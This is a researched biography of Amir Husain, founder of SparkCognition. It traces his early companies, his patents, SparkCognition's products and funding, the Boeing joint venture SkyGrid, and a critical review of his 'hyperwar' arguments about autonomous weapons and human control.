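# Amir Husain: computer scientist, inventor and founder of SparkCognition

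## Education, first companies and patents, to 2012

Amir Husain is a Pakistani-American computer scientist and entrepreneur in Austin, Texas, best known as the founder of the artificial-intelligence company SparkCognition. He has worked on office computing and, later, on software for power plants, drones and the military. With the retired Marine general John R. Allen, he wrote about "hyperwar", conflict so automated that humans make few of its decisions. From 2013 on, his companies worked mainly with machine learning, in which software is built by fitting a model to data instead of writing every rule by hand. His earlier companies sold personalised web pages, and then tools for running an office's computers from a back room. Most accounts of those years originate with Husain, though the University of Texas, the trade press of the time and patent records confirm parts of them.

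### Lahore and Austin

Husain gave the fullest account of his education to Eng (2019) in *Amir Husain Is Building the Future of A.I.*, a first-person piece for Fortune magazine. He left school in Lahore around the eighth grade, wrote software and sold it locally for a few hundred dollars, and started college at 15. At 17 he had a bachelor's degree from the Punjab Institute of Computer Science. Shakil (2018) identifies the Lahore school as Aitchison College in *By Giving Minds to Machines, a Pakistani-American Is Retooling the Future*, a profile for the newspaper The News.

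Husain came to Texas in 1996 because of the Distributed Multimedia Computing Laboratory in Austin, which was working on new technologies for the web. People there told him he was too young, so he enrolled at the University of Texas at Austin for a second bachelor's degree in computer science and, as he told Eng, talked his way into a job at the laboratory at the same time. He then began doctoral study but dropped out in late 1999 to start a company.

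UT Austin College of Natural Sciences' *Distinguished Alum, Author and Serial Entrepreneur to Address Class of 2025* (2025) and Leyva's interview for the college's magazine, *Amir Husain, B.S. ’98, Computer Science*, both report that Husain earned a B.S. in computer science in 1998. Neither mentions the Lahore degree, the laboratory job or the unfinished doctorate, which are based on Husain's own account. Shakil writes that he arrived in the United States at 18, which would put the Lahore degree in about 1995, consistent with his 1998 graduation from UT Austin.

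Husain presented two papers on teaching software at the systems and cybernetics conference of the IEEE, the professional body for electrical engineers. He presented "The Distributed Learning Environment" in 1995, before he moved to Austin, and "The Interaktiv Tutor" in 1997, while he was an undergraduate there. He did not build a business on either. The 1995 paper is the closest thing to independent evidence that he was doing serious technical work as a teenager.

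### Kurion and Inframanage

Husain's first business was Kurion, and he has given two accounts of how it began. He told Singh (2008), who interviewed him for a technology blog, that the company started in 1998, and he mentioned a partner and "a fair amount of venture capital". Eleven years later, he told Eng that it started in late 1999, with two servers built from parts bought on credit cards, and was run out of his apartment. The two descriptions could fit different stages of the company, but the starting dates conflict.

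Kurion made software that let a website offer each visitor a customised version. *Hoover's First to Use Kurion's My.com Solution*, a notice on the trade site InternetNews, describes the first sale, to Hoover's, a publisher of business information that wanted a page its readers could arrange themselves. Rival products required the publisher to sort its content into categories, and readers then ticked boxes. Kurion's product let readers pull in material by keyword without changing the underlying site. Kurion hosted and maintained the service, and the Hoover's version went live after four weeks of preparation. The notice lists J.T. Keating as Kurion's president and chief executive, so the founder was no longer running the company by then.

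In February 2001 iSyndicate, a firm that distributed articles and other content to many websites at once, agreed to buy Kurion, Husain's first company. According to Gilbane's *iSyndicate to Acquire Kurion* (2001), iSyndicate could already distribute content, and Kurion's technology would let it distribute working applications too, by turning a catalogue or a database into a component that other sites could plug in. The parties did not disclose the price. Husain told Eng that the buyer was the largest company of its kind at the time. It was a market leader, but his account leaves out that it was close to failing. By June iSyndicate had agreed to sell its assets to YellowBrix, a competitor in Virginia (Mark, *YellowBrix to Acquire iSyndicate*, 2001), and a bankruptcy court approved the sale at the start of August (Mark, *YellowBrix Finalizes iSyndicate Deal*, 2001).

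Much less is on record about the second company, Inframanage. Husain described it to Eng as a systems management company "for large-scale secure computing", that is, a maker of tools with which administrators look after many machines at once. It merged into ClearCube Technology, another Austin firm, in 2002. (In February 2008 he told Singh that he had been at ClearCube for six and a half years, which points to the second half of 2001.)

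### ClearCube and its blades

Barry Thornton and the former IBM engineer Andrew Heller founded ClearCube in 1997, according to WordDisk's *ClearCube*. The company sold PCs built onto circuit cards called blades, which sat by the dozen in a locked cabinet. Each employee kept only a monitor, keyboard and mouse at the desk. Technicians could repair or replace a PC without visiting anyone's office, and the locked cabinet protected the hard drives from theft.

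Husain became chief technology officer of ClearCube, a hardware company, with the job of developing its software. He told Singh that ClearCube had no software products of its own until 2002. That account may give him slightly too much credit. According to eWeek's *ClearCube Readies Suite Update* (2002), the company was about to announce version 2.1 of its management console that August, so earlier versions probably existed.

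His early patents show what he thought the software should do. Husain, Enright and Thornton (2008), in *Distributed resource manager*, a patent they applied for in November 2002, start from the administrator of a cabinet full of blades, who has to find out which machines are overloaded or failing. The usual methods were to run audits or simply to ask the users, and the inventors call both slow and prone to error. Their alternative hands the job to the blades:

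1. A small program on each blade collects data on its usage, performance, status and load.
2. Two or more blades examine the data at the same time, each applying a set of rules. A rule states the conditions for some action, such as moving a user to another blade, making a backup or shutting a program down.
3. Each blade broadcasts its decision to the others.
4. Where decisions conflict, the blades settle the matter by taking the earliest decision, by following a fixed order of priority, or by taking the decision that the most blades reached.
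5. The system carries out the result, either by itself or after a person has chosen from the proposed actions.

The description also suggests a way to combine several rules that bear on one action. Each rule yields a value *v* for how strongly its conditions hold, and the manager multiplies each value by a weight *w* and adds the results, giving a score of *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + …. This is fairly ambitious automation for 2002, but it is not machine learning in the sense given above, because the claims rely on rules set in advance and don't require a model fitted to past failures.

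### How a virtual desktop works

A blade still gave every user a whole physical computer. The next step was to let users share one. A virtual desktop is a computer session that runs on a machine in a data centre and appears on a simple device at the user's desk; ASIS's *Pocket Workplace* (2008) describes the usual desk equipment as a monitor and keyboard with no hard drive. Husain (2008), in *Maintaining a Pool of Free Virtual Machines on a Server Computer*, a patent application, sets out most of the machinery, which works like this:

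1. A server in the data centre runs a hypervisor, a layer of software that divides one physical computer into several virtual machines. Each has its own operating system and looks to its user like a separate PC.
2. An employee logs in from the device at the desk.
3. A program known as a connection broker decides which virtual machine that employee should get.
4. The server and the device open a remote session. Keystrokes and mouse movements travel to the virtual machine, and the picture of the screen travels back.
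5. When the employee has finished, the machine becomes available to someone else, or the server suspends it and saves its state to disk.

The third step was ClearCube's selling point. Husain claimed in an interview with Singh, while promoting the product, that his company had released the world's first connection broker in 2003. The same interview gives a hardware cost of $1,300 to $1,500 per virtualised seat, so customers in 2008 were buying easier management and better security more than cheap computers.

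The 2008 application deals with a minor problem in this scheme. If the server creates a virtual machine each time somebody logs in, that person has to wait. Husain's solution is to keep spare machines running. An administrator chooses how many, and when a user takes one, the server adds another to replace it.

As filed, the first claim covered little more than a pool, an assignment and a replacement. The claims were much narrower when the patent office granted the patent (Husain, 2012). The granted text in RPX's *Maintaining a pool of free virtual machines on a server computer* requires the replacement to be a machine that already exists in hibernation and that the server wakes. The first claim also requires the server to compare N with the number of further users it could take. If a server can hold 50 users, 47 are logged in and N is five, only three more people can arrive, so the server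 has no reason to wake another machine. Husain is the sole inventor, and ClearCube owned the patent.

### VDIworks

In May 2008 ClearCube moved its software business into a new company, VDIworks, named after the abbreviation for virtual desktop infrastructure. In *ClearCube Spins Off Software Division*, Ferguson (2008) cites an analyst's explanation that a computer maker such as Dell would not work with a software supplier that also sold competing hardware. But the two companies kept the same owners and investors, and ClearCube went on selling, under licence, the management software that Husain's group had built.

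Rick Hoffman, previously the president of ClearCube, initially led VDIworks as its president, and Husain later became its chief executive. Ferguson was doubtful about both companies because neither yet brought in enough new business to be financially sound, and few customers seemed ready to virtualise all their desktops. Hoffman did not expect serious interest until 2009.

In 2013, the Computer History Museum in Mountain View, California, added to its collection a "low cost computing platform" that Husain had invented, according to an early profile by UT Austin Computer Science. The profile doesn't name the machine or its manufacturer. In 2012, Husain had several patent applications pending for "zero clients", stripped-down desk terminals for virtual desktops. The museum's machine may be related to them, but that is a guess.

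### Counting the patents

That early profile credits Husain with 13 patents. UT Austin Computer Science's current profile, *Amir Husain*, credits him with 50. Most of the difference comes from patents granted after the early profile was written. USPTO.report, a website that republishes American patent records, lists 37 patents granted to him up to September 2022. It omits two that he filed under a shorter form of his name, which appear in Patent Leaderboard's *Syed M. Amir Husain*.

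| Source | Date | Stated total | Grants in the USPTO.report list by then | With the shorter name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UT Austin Computer Science, early profile | about mid-2015 | 13 | 13 | 14 |
| Shakil | November 2018 | 27 | 26 | 28 |
| Eng | February 2019 | 27 | 27 | 29 |
| UT Austin Computer Science, current profile | 2025 or later | 50 | 37 (to September 2022) | 39 |

A total of 33 that was circulating in early 2020 also fits, because the list had reached 31 by then and entries under the shorter name account for the other two. The published totals up to 2020 are therefore about right and, if anything, slightly low.

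The figure of 50 is harder to test. Patent Leaderboard's *Syed Mohammad Amir Husain* shows 63 patents in 2026, but it seems to combine the patents of more than one person. Five belong to the bank Goldman Sachs and three to the Japanese telephone company NTT Docomo, neither of which is part of Husain's career. ClearCube, SparkCognition and SkyGrid (a later venture with Boeing) account for 47. Adding the two patents under the shorter name gives 49, so 50 is believable. Matching by name can also miss patents, as in Trea's *Syed Mohammad Amir Husain*, which lists only seven.

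A granted patent means that an examiner accepted its claims as new and not obvious, not that anyone built the invention or paid for it. A large total can also come from a few ideas. Eight of the 37 grants in the USPTO.report list are for zero clients that differ in one feature each, such as Bluetooth, wireless networking or a serial port. Applications are even weaker evidence. Husain's profiles gave "over 40" as pending both in about 2015 and in 2018, and several of his 2004 applications do not appear in the list as grants.

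By the end of 2012, Husain had eight granted patents, all owned by ClearCube. He co-invented seven with Todd Enright and Barry Thornton and was the sole inventor of the other, which covered a pool of virtual machines.

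## Building SparkCognition and launching SkyGrid, 2013 to 2022

Husain founded SparkCognition in Austin in 2013. His software at ClearCube had followed prewritten rules to manage computers. SparkCognition's products would instead learn from data what a healthy machine or a harmless file looks like, and flag anything that didn't fit the pattern.

Husain told Eng that businesses were sceptical of artificial intelligence at first, but that around 2012 he felt things changing because algorithms and computers had improved. He didn't say which improvements he meant. The best-known result of that year came from the University of Toronto, where researchers used graphics chips to train a neural network that won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. In a profile by Greengard for the consulting firm Insigniam, Husain also argued that software now monitors so much physical equipment that people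 cannot keep up with the data, and that security analysts cannot take new malware apart fast enough to catalogue it. That argument is about demand, and it fits the customers he went after, such as power companies, oil producers and security teams.

SparkCognition's first investor was MSD Capital, the private investment fund of Michael Dell, founder of the computer maker Dell. By October 2014 the company had also raised money from T. B. Pickens III, chief executive of the space-technology firm Astrotech, and The Entrepreneurs' Fund, a Californian venture firm.

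### IBM Watson

SparkCognition started out in computer security. In a joint announcement with IBM, SparkCognition (2014) described a service called Cognitive Security Insights and named one client, the examination-software firm ExamSoft. SparkCognition's algorithms searched a client's security data for unusual patterns, tried to filter out false alarms, and produced new settings for web servers and remote logins. The service also used Watson, IBM's system for answering questions in ordinary language. The two companies had been training Watson on product manuals, threat research and configuration advice so that security workers could ask it about a threat and how to deal with it.

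The partnership was not very exclusive, since IBM counted more than 3,300 organisations and individuals who had shared ideas for Watson applications. But SparkCognition had won an IBM app competition that year, and it was probably one of the few to have a joint press release with IBM. Husain told Greengard that the ExamSoft system cut the time staff spent on security tasks by 20 to 50 percent, but he did not explain how this was measured.

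Husain also advised IBM, though sources describe the role differently. Eng calls him a founding member of the board of advisers for IBM Watson. Husain told Sramana Mitra, in an interview about the security product, that he had served on IBM's advisory board for cognitive computing. SparkCognition described him in a company release as "advisor and board member to IBM Watson". These descriptions probably all refer to the same position. Watson was a business unit of IBM, so "board member" here means an adviser, not a company director.

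### The products

By the time of Greengard's profile, the company sold four main products. SparkSecure continued the security work with Watson, SparkPredict forecast machine failures, DeepArmor detected malware, and DeepNLP (short for natural language processing) analysed text. According to a SparkCognition slide deck (2020), the company's text software extracts information from documents and sorts it into structured data. Such a program might, for example, turn several thousand repair notes into a table with the part, fault and date of each repair, which other software could then search or count.

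SparkPredict was for predictive maintenance, which means using sensor data to forecast when a machine will fail, so that its owner can repair it first. Many plants instead service machines on a fixed schedule, or wait for a reading to cross a fixed limit. The predictive method has five steps:

1. Sensors on the machine record its temperature, vibration, oil level and so on.
2. Software fits a model to readings from a period when the machine was healthy. The model then predicts what each sensor should read under current conditions, such as the present load.
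3. The software compares prediction and reading, and combines the differences into a deviation score.
4. If the score passes a threshold, the software raises an alarm.
5. The time between the alarm and the failure is the lead time. It has to be long enough for the owner to get a spare part and plan a shutdown.

SparkCognition's *AI-based Predictive Analytics for Industrial Maintenance* (2018), a data sheet for SparkPredict, describes much the same process. The product turned deviations from normal behaviour into a risk index and showed engineers which sensors had contributed most to it. It also used the engineers' assessments of past alarms as training data for the model.

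In this invented example, a healthy turbine's bearing temperature in degrees Celsius is about 40 + 0.2 × *P*, where *P* is the power output in megawatts. The typical error (standard deviation) is 1.5 degrees. Vibration is about 2.0 millimetres per second at any load, with a typical error of 0.2. For each sensor, *z* is the difference between the reading and the prediction, divided by the typical error. The deviation score is *D* = √(*z*₁² + *z*₂²), and the alarm threshold is 4.

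| Day | Output | Expected temperature | Actual temperature | *z*₁ | Actual vibration | *z*₂ | *D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 MW | 60.0 | 60.9 | 0.6 | 2.16 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 30 | 100 MW | 60.0 | 62.7 | 1.8 | 2.48 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| 45 | 70 MW | 54.0 | 58.5 | 3.0 | 2.80 | 4.0 | 5.0 |

The alarm goes off on day 45. If the bearing fails on day 75, the lead time is 30 days. The bearing is cooler on day 45 than on day 1, so a fixed temperature limit would have missed the fault. The model detects it because the bearing is too hot for such a light load.

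A threshold of 2.5 would have triggered the alarm by day 30, at least 45 days ahead, but a lower threshold also produces more false alarms. If the errors of a healthy machine are independent and follow the normal bell curve, the chance that *D* exceeds a threshold *t* on a given day is e^(−*t*²/2). With one check a day, a threshold of 4 gives a false alarm about once in eight years, and 2.5 gives about 16 a year. A long lead time therefore means little unless the vendor also reports the false alarm rate.

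### What customers got from SparkPredict

The most detailed customer result is in SparkCognition's *Predicting Rare Failures in Hydro Turbines* (2021), a case study of an unnamed hydropower company. The company had lost a generator for a month, at an estimated cost of $1.5 million, and its existing software had given no useful warning. The company gave SparkCognition two years of data from one turbine that had failed several times in 2015 and 2016. SparkCognition's data scientists selected 40 sensor readings and built a model of the turbine's normal behaviour within six weeks. The model flagged the failures more than a month ahead and identified nine sensors whose readings had shifted, some by as much as 40 percent.

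This test searched past data for signs of failures the client already knew about. It is much easier to find a warning in old data than to act on one in real time, when nobody knows whether a failure is coming. The case study also gives no count of false alarms, although they were one of the client's main complaints about its old system. The client was impressed enough to start evaluating SparkPredict on four more turbines.

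SparkCognition's *Identifying Vane Failure in Turbine Data* reports a similar exercise on a combustion turbine that broke down in late 2015. The breakdown caused nearly two months of downtime and cost up to $30 million. Models built on two years of the turbine's data gave a month's warning of the failure. The same case study includes a 30 percent cost reduction, but this is only what the operator expected to save.

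Two results from offshore oil are more informative, though both are the company's own figures, repeated by an online directory of case studies. *Major Oil Platform Operator achieves 75% early failure detection with SparkCognition* describes an operator that wanted at least four days' notice of failures. It supplied two years of "blind" sensor data, which presumably means that SparkCognition did not know when the failures had happened and so could not fit its model to them. In *E&P Company improves offshore production and prevents pump failure*, a model of one pump, built from more than 300 data values, detected 75 percent of known past failures 2 to 12 days ahead. Once in use, according to the directory, it helped to prevent a real failure, and the customer expected that alert to be worth more than $5 million. Such a system still misses one failure in four, but it can easily pay for itself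 when lost production costs up to $500,000 a day.

SparkCognition measured all of these results itself. In its 2018 data sheet, it also advertised "70-80% predictive accuracy" and "20X advance failure warning" without defining either, so these figures are of little use to a buyer. Some of the work Husain publicised was still a plan. In early 2019, he told Eng that the company was working with Mitsubishi Hitachi Power Systems on the world's first autonomous power plant.

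### An outside test of DeepArmor

DeepArmor is better supported by evidence because an independent laboratory in Austria tested it. Traditional antivirus software compares files with signatures, the identifying marks of known malware, so it can miss threats that nobody has catalogued. DeepArmor used a model trained to recognise what malicious files tend to have in common.

AV-Comparatives' *Business Security Test* (2019) covered 19 products between August and November of that year. In one part, the lab exposed protected computers to 844 web attacks, and DeepArmor stopped 828, or 98.1 percent. It ranked 13th of the 17 products with published scores, behind Microsoft and Kaspersky but ahead of the much better-known CrowdStrike. In another part, the lab tried 1,278 malware samples that were already on the computer or arrived over a local network. DeepArmor was one of three products that stopped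 them all.

DeepArmor was also the only product with a "high" rate of false alarms on non-business and uncommon software, which on the lab's scale means between 51 and 100 wrongly flagged programs. Nine products had five or fewer. DeepArmor had no false alarms on common business software, and neither did any other product in the test. A low threshold for flagging programs probably contributed to its perfect detection score, especially since SparkCognition had asked the lab to turn on all the policy and attack settings.

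SparkCognition's *AV-Comparatives Malware Protection Test Fact Sheet* (2019) accurately advertised the 100 percent score and the zero false alarms on business software. Companies that wrote their own programs had more reason to care about the "high" rating, which the lab gave partly for their benefit. DeepArmor was still a competent product, and AV-Comparatives approved it in the late 2020 tests.

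### Funding and valuation

SparkCognition had raised $72.5 million by February 2019, most of it in its second major funding round, the Series B. Greengard reports $32.5 million from a round led by Boeing's venture arm, HorizonX, and Verizon Ventures. A later news report republished by SparkCognition gives the Series B as $56.5 million and dates it to 2018. The round may have taken in more money after it was first announced.

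In October 2019, SparkCognition (2019) announced its next round, naming March Capital Partners as the lead investor and Temasek, Singapore's state investment company, as one of the new investors. The former Australian prime minister Malcolm Turnbull also invested. Gottsegen (2019), in *SparkCognition Closes $100M to Become ‘One of the Most Valuable Startups’*, cites the data firm PitchBook for the company's value at that point. In January 2022, SparkCognition (2022) announced another round, which made the company a unicorn, a privately held start-up that its investors value at $1 billion or more.

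| Date | New money | Total raised | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | earlier rounds | $72.5 million | not stated |
| October 2019 | $100 million | $175 million | over $725 million (PitchBook) |
| January 2022 | $123 million | $300 million | above $1.4 billion (company) |

The $1.4 billion valuation is the price per share in the latest round multiplied by the total number of shares, not an amount anyone paid. If the whole $123 million bought new shares, the 2022 investors received less than 9 percent of the company. Their shares may also have carried rights that ordinary shares lacked, such as priority in repayment. If so, the valuation overstates what the other shares were worth. It does show that professional investors expected the company to grow. Some of them, including March Capital and Temasek, had been shareholders since 2019 and presumably knew its accounts, but they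 also stood to gain on paper from a higher price.

The 2022 announcement doesn't give SparkCognition's revenue. It gives revenue growth of 90 percent twice, once as the average annual rate since 2015 and once as the rate for the latest year. Growing 90 percent a year for six years multiplies revenue by 47, which would turn $100,000 into $4.7 million or $1 million into $47 million. SiliconANGLE's *AI startup SparkCognition raises $123M on a unicorn valuation of $1.4B* (2022) noted that the company had provided no specific numbers. Its headcount of just over 300, with plans to hire another 150 that year, gives a rough idea of its size. SparkCognition had bought three companies in 2021, so some of that year's growth may have come from acquisitions.

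A valuation doesn't show whether the products worked either. The customer list was strong. Greengard names BP, Honeywell and Duke Energy, and SiliconANGLE adds Hitachi High-Technologies, Lenovo and the Norwegian oil company Aker BP. But the list doesn't distinguish small trials from large contracts, and some of the companies on it had other ties to SparkCognition. Dell Technologies was a client while Michael Dell's fund was a shareholder. Boeing was an investor, a partner and, from 2018, the co-owner of a new company.

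### SkyGrid: the plan

On 20 November 2018, Boeing and SparkCognition announced SkyGrid, a jointly owned company. American Machinist's *Boeing to Co-Develop Air-Traffic Control for Drones* (2018) notes that HorizonX had already invested in SparkCognition and that Boeing valued the market for urban air travel at $3 trillion. Husain became chief executive of SkyGrid and kept the same job at SparkCognition.

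SkyGrid was meant to make airspace management software, which plans, authorises and tracks flights of drones and other uncrewed aircraft. According to Boeing (2018), customers would use it for package delivery, industrial inspections and emergency assistance. The larger aim was to fit self-flying cargo and passenger aircraft into the world's airspace, and Boeing's head of the project spoke of transport for "billions of people".

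Zehra Akbar, SkyGrid's senior director of strategy and operations, explained the technology to Commercial UAV News during the pandemic. She said AI would choose routes using data on traffic, weather and ground risks, keep drones away from other aircraft, and adjust flight plans when conditions changed. It would also predict failures from a drone's sensor data, much as SparkPredict did for turbines, and detect malware on board.

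SkyGrid described two uses for blockchain, a record in which each entry carries a cryptographic fingerprint of the entry before it. If somebody alters an old entry, the later fingerprints no longer match, and anyone with an unaltered copy can see the change. A SkyGrid white paper summarised by Unmanned Airspace proposed giving each drone a unique ID and keeping its flights and repairs in such a record, so that investigators could trust the logs after an accident. The second use was to enforce rules through "smart contracts", small programs that run on the blockchain. SkyGrid said a company could require at least 40 percent battery and wind below 25 miles per hour, and the system would authorise only flights that met every condition.

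The case for AI is easier to accept than the case for blockchain. Ordinary software can check a battery level as well as a blockchain can. Tamper-proof logs are a better reason to use one, but their security depends on who holds the copies. Akbar argued that a decentralised record is safer because there is no single database to attack, yet SkyGrid later told Commercial UAV News that it had built a private blockchain. If one company controls all the copies of a private chain, it can rewrite them, so outsiders still have to trust that company. Storing an entry on a blockchain also does not make it accurate if it was false when recorded. Akbar's strongest claim was that blockchain and AI security together could protect drones from "all kinds of attacks", including fake satellite-navigation signals. Those signals reach the drone's receiver by radio, and it is not clear how a ledger or a malware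 scanner would stop them.

### SkyGrid: what it had delivered by 2022

SkyGrid delivered working software for drone pilots, but by the end of 2022 the passenger side of the plan had only reached simulations and discussions.

SkyGrid's main public product was Flight Control, a free iPad app launched in September 2020 (SkyGrid, 2020). The company had previously built custom versions of its platform for selected companies, Commercial UAV News reported. Pilots could use the app to check the airspace, plan a mission and have the drone survey an area by itself while computer vision detected objects. The app also connected to LAANC, through which approved companies pass on near-real-time permission to fly in controlled airspace. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, lists 726 airports covered by LAANC on its page *UAS Data Exchange (LAANC)*.

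SkyGrid released the app worldwide for iPhone and iPad on 23 February 2022 (SkyGrid, 2022). Pilots on an online forum soon pointed out that some of its airspace data was out of date. SkyGrid replied that the regulator had changed the maps after the app came out, in one case a day later, and promised a fix by the end of March. That is a reasonable explanation for a new app, but the system was supposed to be good at keeping up with changing airspace.

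There is little evidence that DeepArmor flew on drones. On 19 January 2021, SparkCognition (2021) announced a collaboration "to deploy AI-powered cybersecurity directly on drones", under a headline that presented the deployment as done. In another version of the announcement on its site, SparkCognition (2021) says only that the product "is designed to be deployed" on drones. In *SparkCognition readies AI-powered cyber protection for UAVs*, an article for the defence publisher Janes, Cowan calls it a concept. SparkCognition's general manager, Logan Jones, told Cowan that he mainly had in mind a drone small enough to fit in a backpack. On such a drone, the software would have to run within tight limits on size, weight and power. Cowan reports no flights or test results.

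In July 2021, SkyGrid joined a NASA programme to prepare for air taxis and cargo aircraft. SkyGrid (2021) called this an "award", and Husain said it would let the company show how far it had come "in a very brief time". NASA's *Advanced Air Mobility National Campaign Partners* describes the agreements as non-reimbursable, so NASA did not pay the companies for their work. The document lists SkyGrid twice, as a partner for infrastructure and for airspace simulations.

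The simulations are the best outside test of SkyGrid's software. *National Campaign (NC)-1 Strategic Conflict Management Simulation (X4) Final Report* (Cheng, Witzberger and colleagues, 2022) describes a year of work with SkyGrid and six other companies on managing simulated air taxi traffic. All seven companies passed the seven required rounds of software tests, which covered tasks such as submitting a flight plan, getting permission to enter airspace, and changing a route around a closed area.

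NASA also ran two joint simulations, one after the fifth round and one after the seventh. It put the participants, including itself, into three groups of three, and each group handled up to 96 simulated flights together. The joint simulations went less well. In both, two groups only partially completed the exercise and one did not complete it. Some flights never entered the system, and some landing sites ended up with more traffic than they could take. When part of the airspace closed, two groups rerouted all six affected flights and the third rerouted four. Cheng and colleagues do not say which companies were in which group, so it is unclear whether SkyGrid was responsible for any of the failures. Every participant, including SkyGrid, dealt with crowded landing sites in the simplest way, by holding aircraft on the ground rather than rerouting them.

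SkyGrid also joined the air taxi developer Wisk Aero in a series of exercises that NASA held over video calls. The participants talked through imagined flights to work out who should send what information to whom. NASA's *Airspace Automation Flight Tabletop Exercise* (20 December 2022) reported that the role of a company like SkyGrid in exchanging air taxi data was still unclear.

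## How Husain came to write on AI and warfare, 2015 to 2022

Husain's writing on war grew out of SparkCognition's first business, computer security, where attackers and defenders were already automating. An attacker's program can search thousands of machines for a weak point, and an analyst who has to approve every countermeasure may respond too late. According to C4ISRNET, a defence news site that interviewed him in August 2017, Husain had worked for years on automated attack and defence when he met John R. Allen, a retired Marine general. Allen had been thinking about autonomy in war as a strategist. C4ISRNET reported that their talks began "a few years ago", which would fit 2015.

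Allen had commanded NATO's force in Afghanistan and then served as President Obama's envoy to the coalition against Islamic State. On 21 June 2016 he joined SparkCognition's board of directors. In the company's announcement, which was about cybersecurity, Allen spoke of threats to critical infrastructure, and nobody mentioned autonomous weapons (SparkCognition, 2016).

The Pentagon was already debating autonomous weapons. In May 2016 Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, asked how the United States would respond if rivals let machines make faster decisions, "even if they're bad" (quoted in slides by Scharre, 2018). That August Frank Kendall, the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer, warned that the country might hobble itself by insisting on human control, according to Breaking Defense's *Should US Unleash War Robots?* (2016). Allen and Husain added a name and a fuller theory to this existing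 debate.

They set out both in "On Hyperwar", published in July 2017 in Proceedings, the US Naval Institute's magazine. Breaking Defense summarised it as a vision of battles too fast for the human mind, in which AI chooses tactics and targets largely on its own. The same month, General Paul Selva, the second-highest US military officer, said he wanted to keep humans involved in decisions to kill.

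The word "hyperwar" predates Husain and Allen's use of it. *When machines will do the planning, executing, and adapting*, an extract from their later book, traces it to the Second World War, when it meant a global war with many theatres at once. MeriTalk (2018) adds a use from the first Gulf War, for coordinated attacks with smart bombs, stealth aircraft and electronic weapons. Allen and Husain redefined it as conflict distinguished by its speed rather than its size, in which human decision-making is "almost entirely absent" from the cycle of seeing, deciding and acting.

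Husain's book for general readers, *The Sentient Machine: The Coming Age of Artificial Intelligence*, also came out in 2017, according to his biography at a Washington think tank. *Hyperwar: Conflict and Competition in the AI Century*, a collection of essays by several authors, followed in 2018. Husain returned to the subject in November 2021 as the sole author of an article in PRISM, a journal of the US National Defense University.

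### The argument from speed

The theory starts from John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel who described combat as a repeated cycle of four steps: observe, orient, decide and act. This is the OODA loop. A side that completes it faster can act before its opponent has understood the last move. Husain (2021), in *AI is Shaping the Future of War*, the PRISM article, treats a war as a huge number of small loops inside larger ones, and argues that AI can speed up every part:

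1. To observe, software reads the output of far more sensors than people could watch.
2. To orient, it identifies the forces on each side and estimates their relative strength in each small area.
3. To decide, it searches for the plan that does the most damage with the smallest force and the fewest losses.
4. To act, it coordinates many drones or other weapons at once.

Husain's example of the middle steps is the "correlation of forces", a calculation planners already use to compare two armies. He proposes dividing the battlefield into cells of space and time and calculating it for each one. An AI could improve its estimates by practising against itself millions of times. No commander could follow thousands of changing cells, let alone act on them in time.

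Human approval then becomes the bottleneck. In an invented example, a human staff needs one minute for each of the four steps. Software cuts each step to one second, but an officer still takes 20 seconds to approve the result. The cycle falls from 240 seconds to 24, and approval takes up 83 percent of it. Without the officer, the cycle would take four seconds, so a side that keeps the officer takes six times as long as one that doesn't.

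Speed also lets a small force beat a larger one piece by piece. If 1,000 defenders are spread evenly over 20 sites, each site has 50. An attacking force of 200 is outnumbered five to one overall, but it has a four-to-one advantage wherever it strikes. It keeps that advantage only if it attacks and leaves before reinforcements arrive. Fast machines make this easier, but they also let the defender's reinforcements arrive sooner.

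Husain and Allen wrote in their book that a well-coordinated smaller force "usually will prevail" under these conditions. Husain's later claim in PRISM is harder to defend, because he wrote that a small AI-controlled force could "always" outmanoeuvre and outmass a much larger conventional one at critical points.

The other half of the argument is cost. In another Proceedings article, *AI Will Change the Balance of Power* (August 2018), Allen and Husain argued that autonomous systems would weaken the old link between a country's military strength and its number of fit soldiers. PRISM compares an American attack helicopter with the Turkish TB2 drone. The helicopter costs $100 million to $125 million, carries 8 to 16 anti-tank missiles and can stay over an area for about two and a half hours. The TB2 costs about $2 million, carries two missiles and can stay for 24 hours. For $100 million, a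 country could buy 50 drones carrying 100 missiles in total.

This comparison leaves out ground crews, control stations and losses to air defences, but the gap is large enough that some correction for these wouldn't close it. The comparison doesn't show that human approval is too slow, however. Husain himself says the TB2s in Azerbaijan's war with Armenia were flown by pilots who may have been hundreds of miles away. The TB2s' success is evidence for buying cheap drones, which a military could do without giving up human control.

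### Bans, human approval and the laws of war

Husain considers a ban on fully autonomous weapons unworkable, and in PRISM he describes the idea that one could succeed as amusing. He argues that AI is a science like physics, not a large object like a nuclear weapon that inspectors can detect and count. He is right that inspection would be difficult, since a software update could remove the need for human approval without changing a drone's appearance. But a treaty can forbid one use of a science without forbidding the science itself, as the ban on chemical weapons did.

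He was more cautious about reducing human control in 2017. He told C4ISRNET that firing a weapon might need a human in the loop, someone who must approve the action first, "for the foreseeable future", particularly in peacetime and low-intensity conflict. People would also decide whether to start a war. He wanted a balance because giving up too much control too soon would endanger safety, while keeping too much would leave the United States losing to faster enemies. The PRISM article has no such rule about who should approve an attack. It predicts that human control over most decisions will shrink, and asks why the country isn't "moving faster to embrace the inevitable".

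A middle option is for a human to supervise the machine and stop it if necessary. American Security Project's *Hyperwar* calls this human "on the loop", as distinct from in the loop. The Phalanx gun, for example, can pick out threats by radar and fire on its own while a person watches. Supervision avoids the 20-second delay in the example above, but a supervisor can't usefully veto a decision that is over before anyone has understood it.

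Husain said in 2017 that both crewed and uncrewed systems must obey the laws of armed conflict, and that international law should punish anyone who fields systems that break them. He also thought autonomy could save civilians, because a swarm could take risks that a commander wouldn't ask of a soldier, getting close enough to confirm its target and use a small charge. PRISM doesn't discuss the laws of war.

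In 2017 Husain listed explainability, which lets people trace and check a system's decisions, among the technologies the government should fund first. In the opening paragraph of his 2021 article he called for "safer, more explainable AI systems", but none of the four reforms at the end of the article requires a system to be explainable or sets a test for explainability.

### The evidence in PRISM

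Husain supports his forecast that AI "eventually wins" with two SparkCognition projects. In 2017 the company worked on software to decide when an aircraft should abandon a take-off, a choice a pilot may have only seconds to make. The software used reinforcement learning, improving by trial and error guided by a score, and Husain wrote that it was faster and more accurate than humans. In 2018 SparkCognition moved on to defensive counter-air scenarios, in which several fighters protect an area from enemy aircraft, and he reported that the AI "performed amazingly well".

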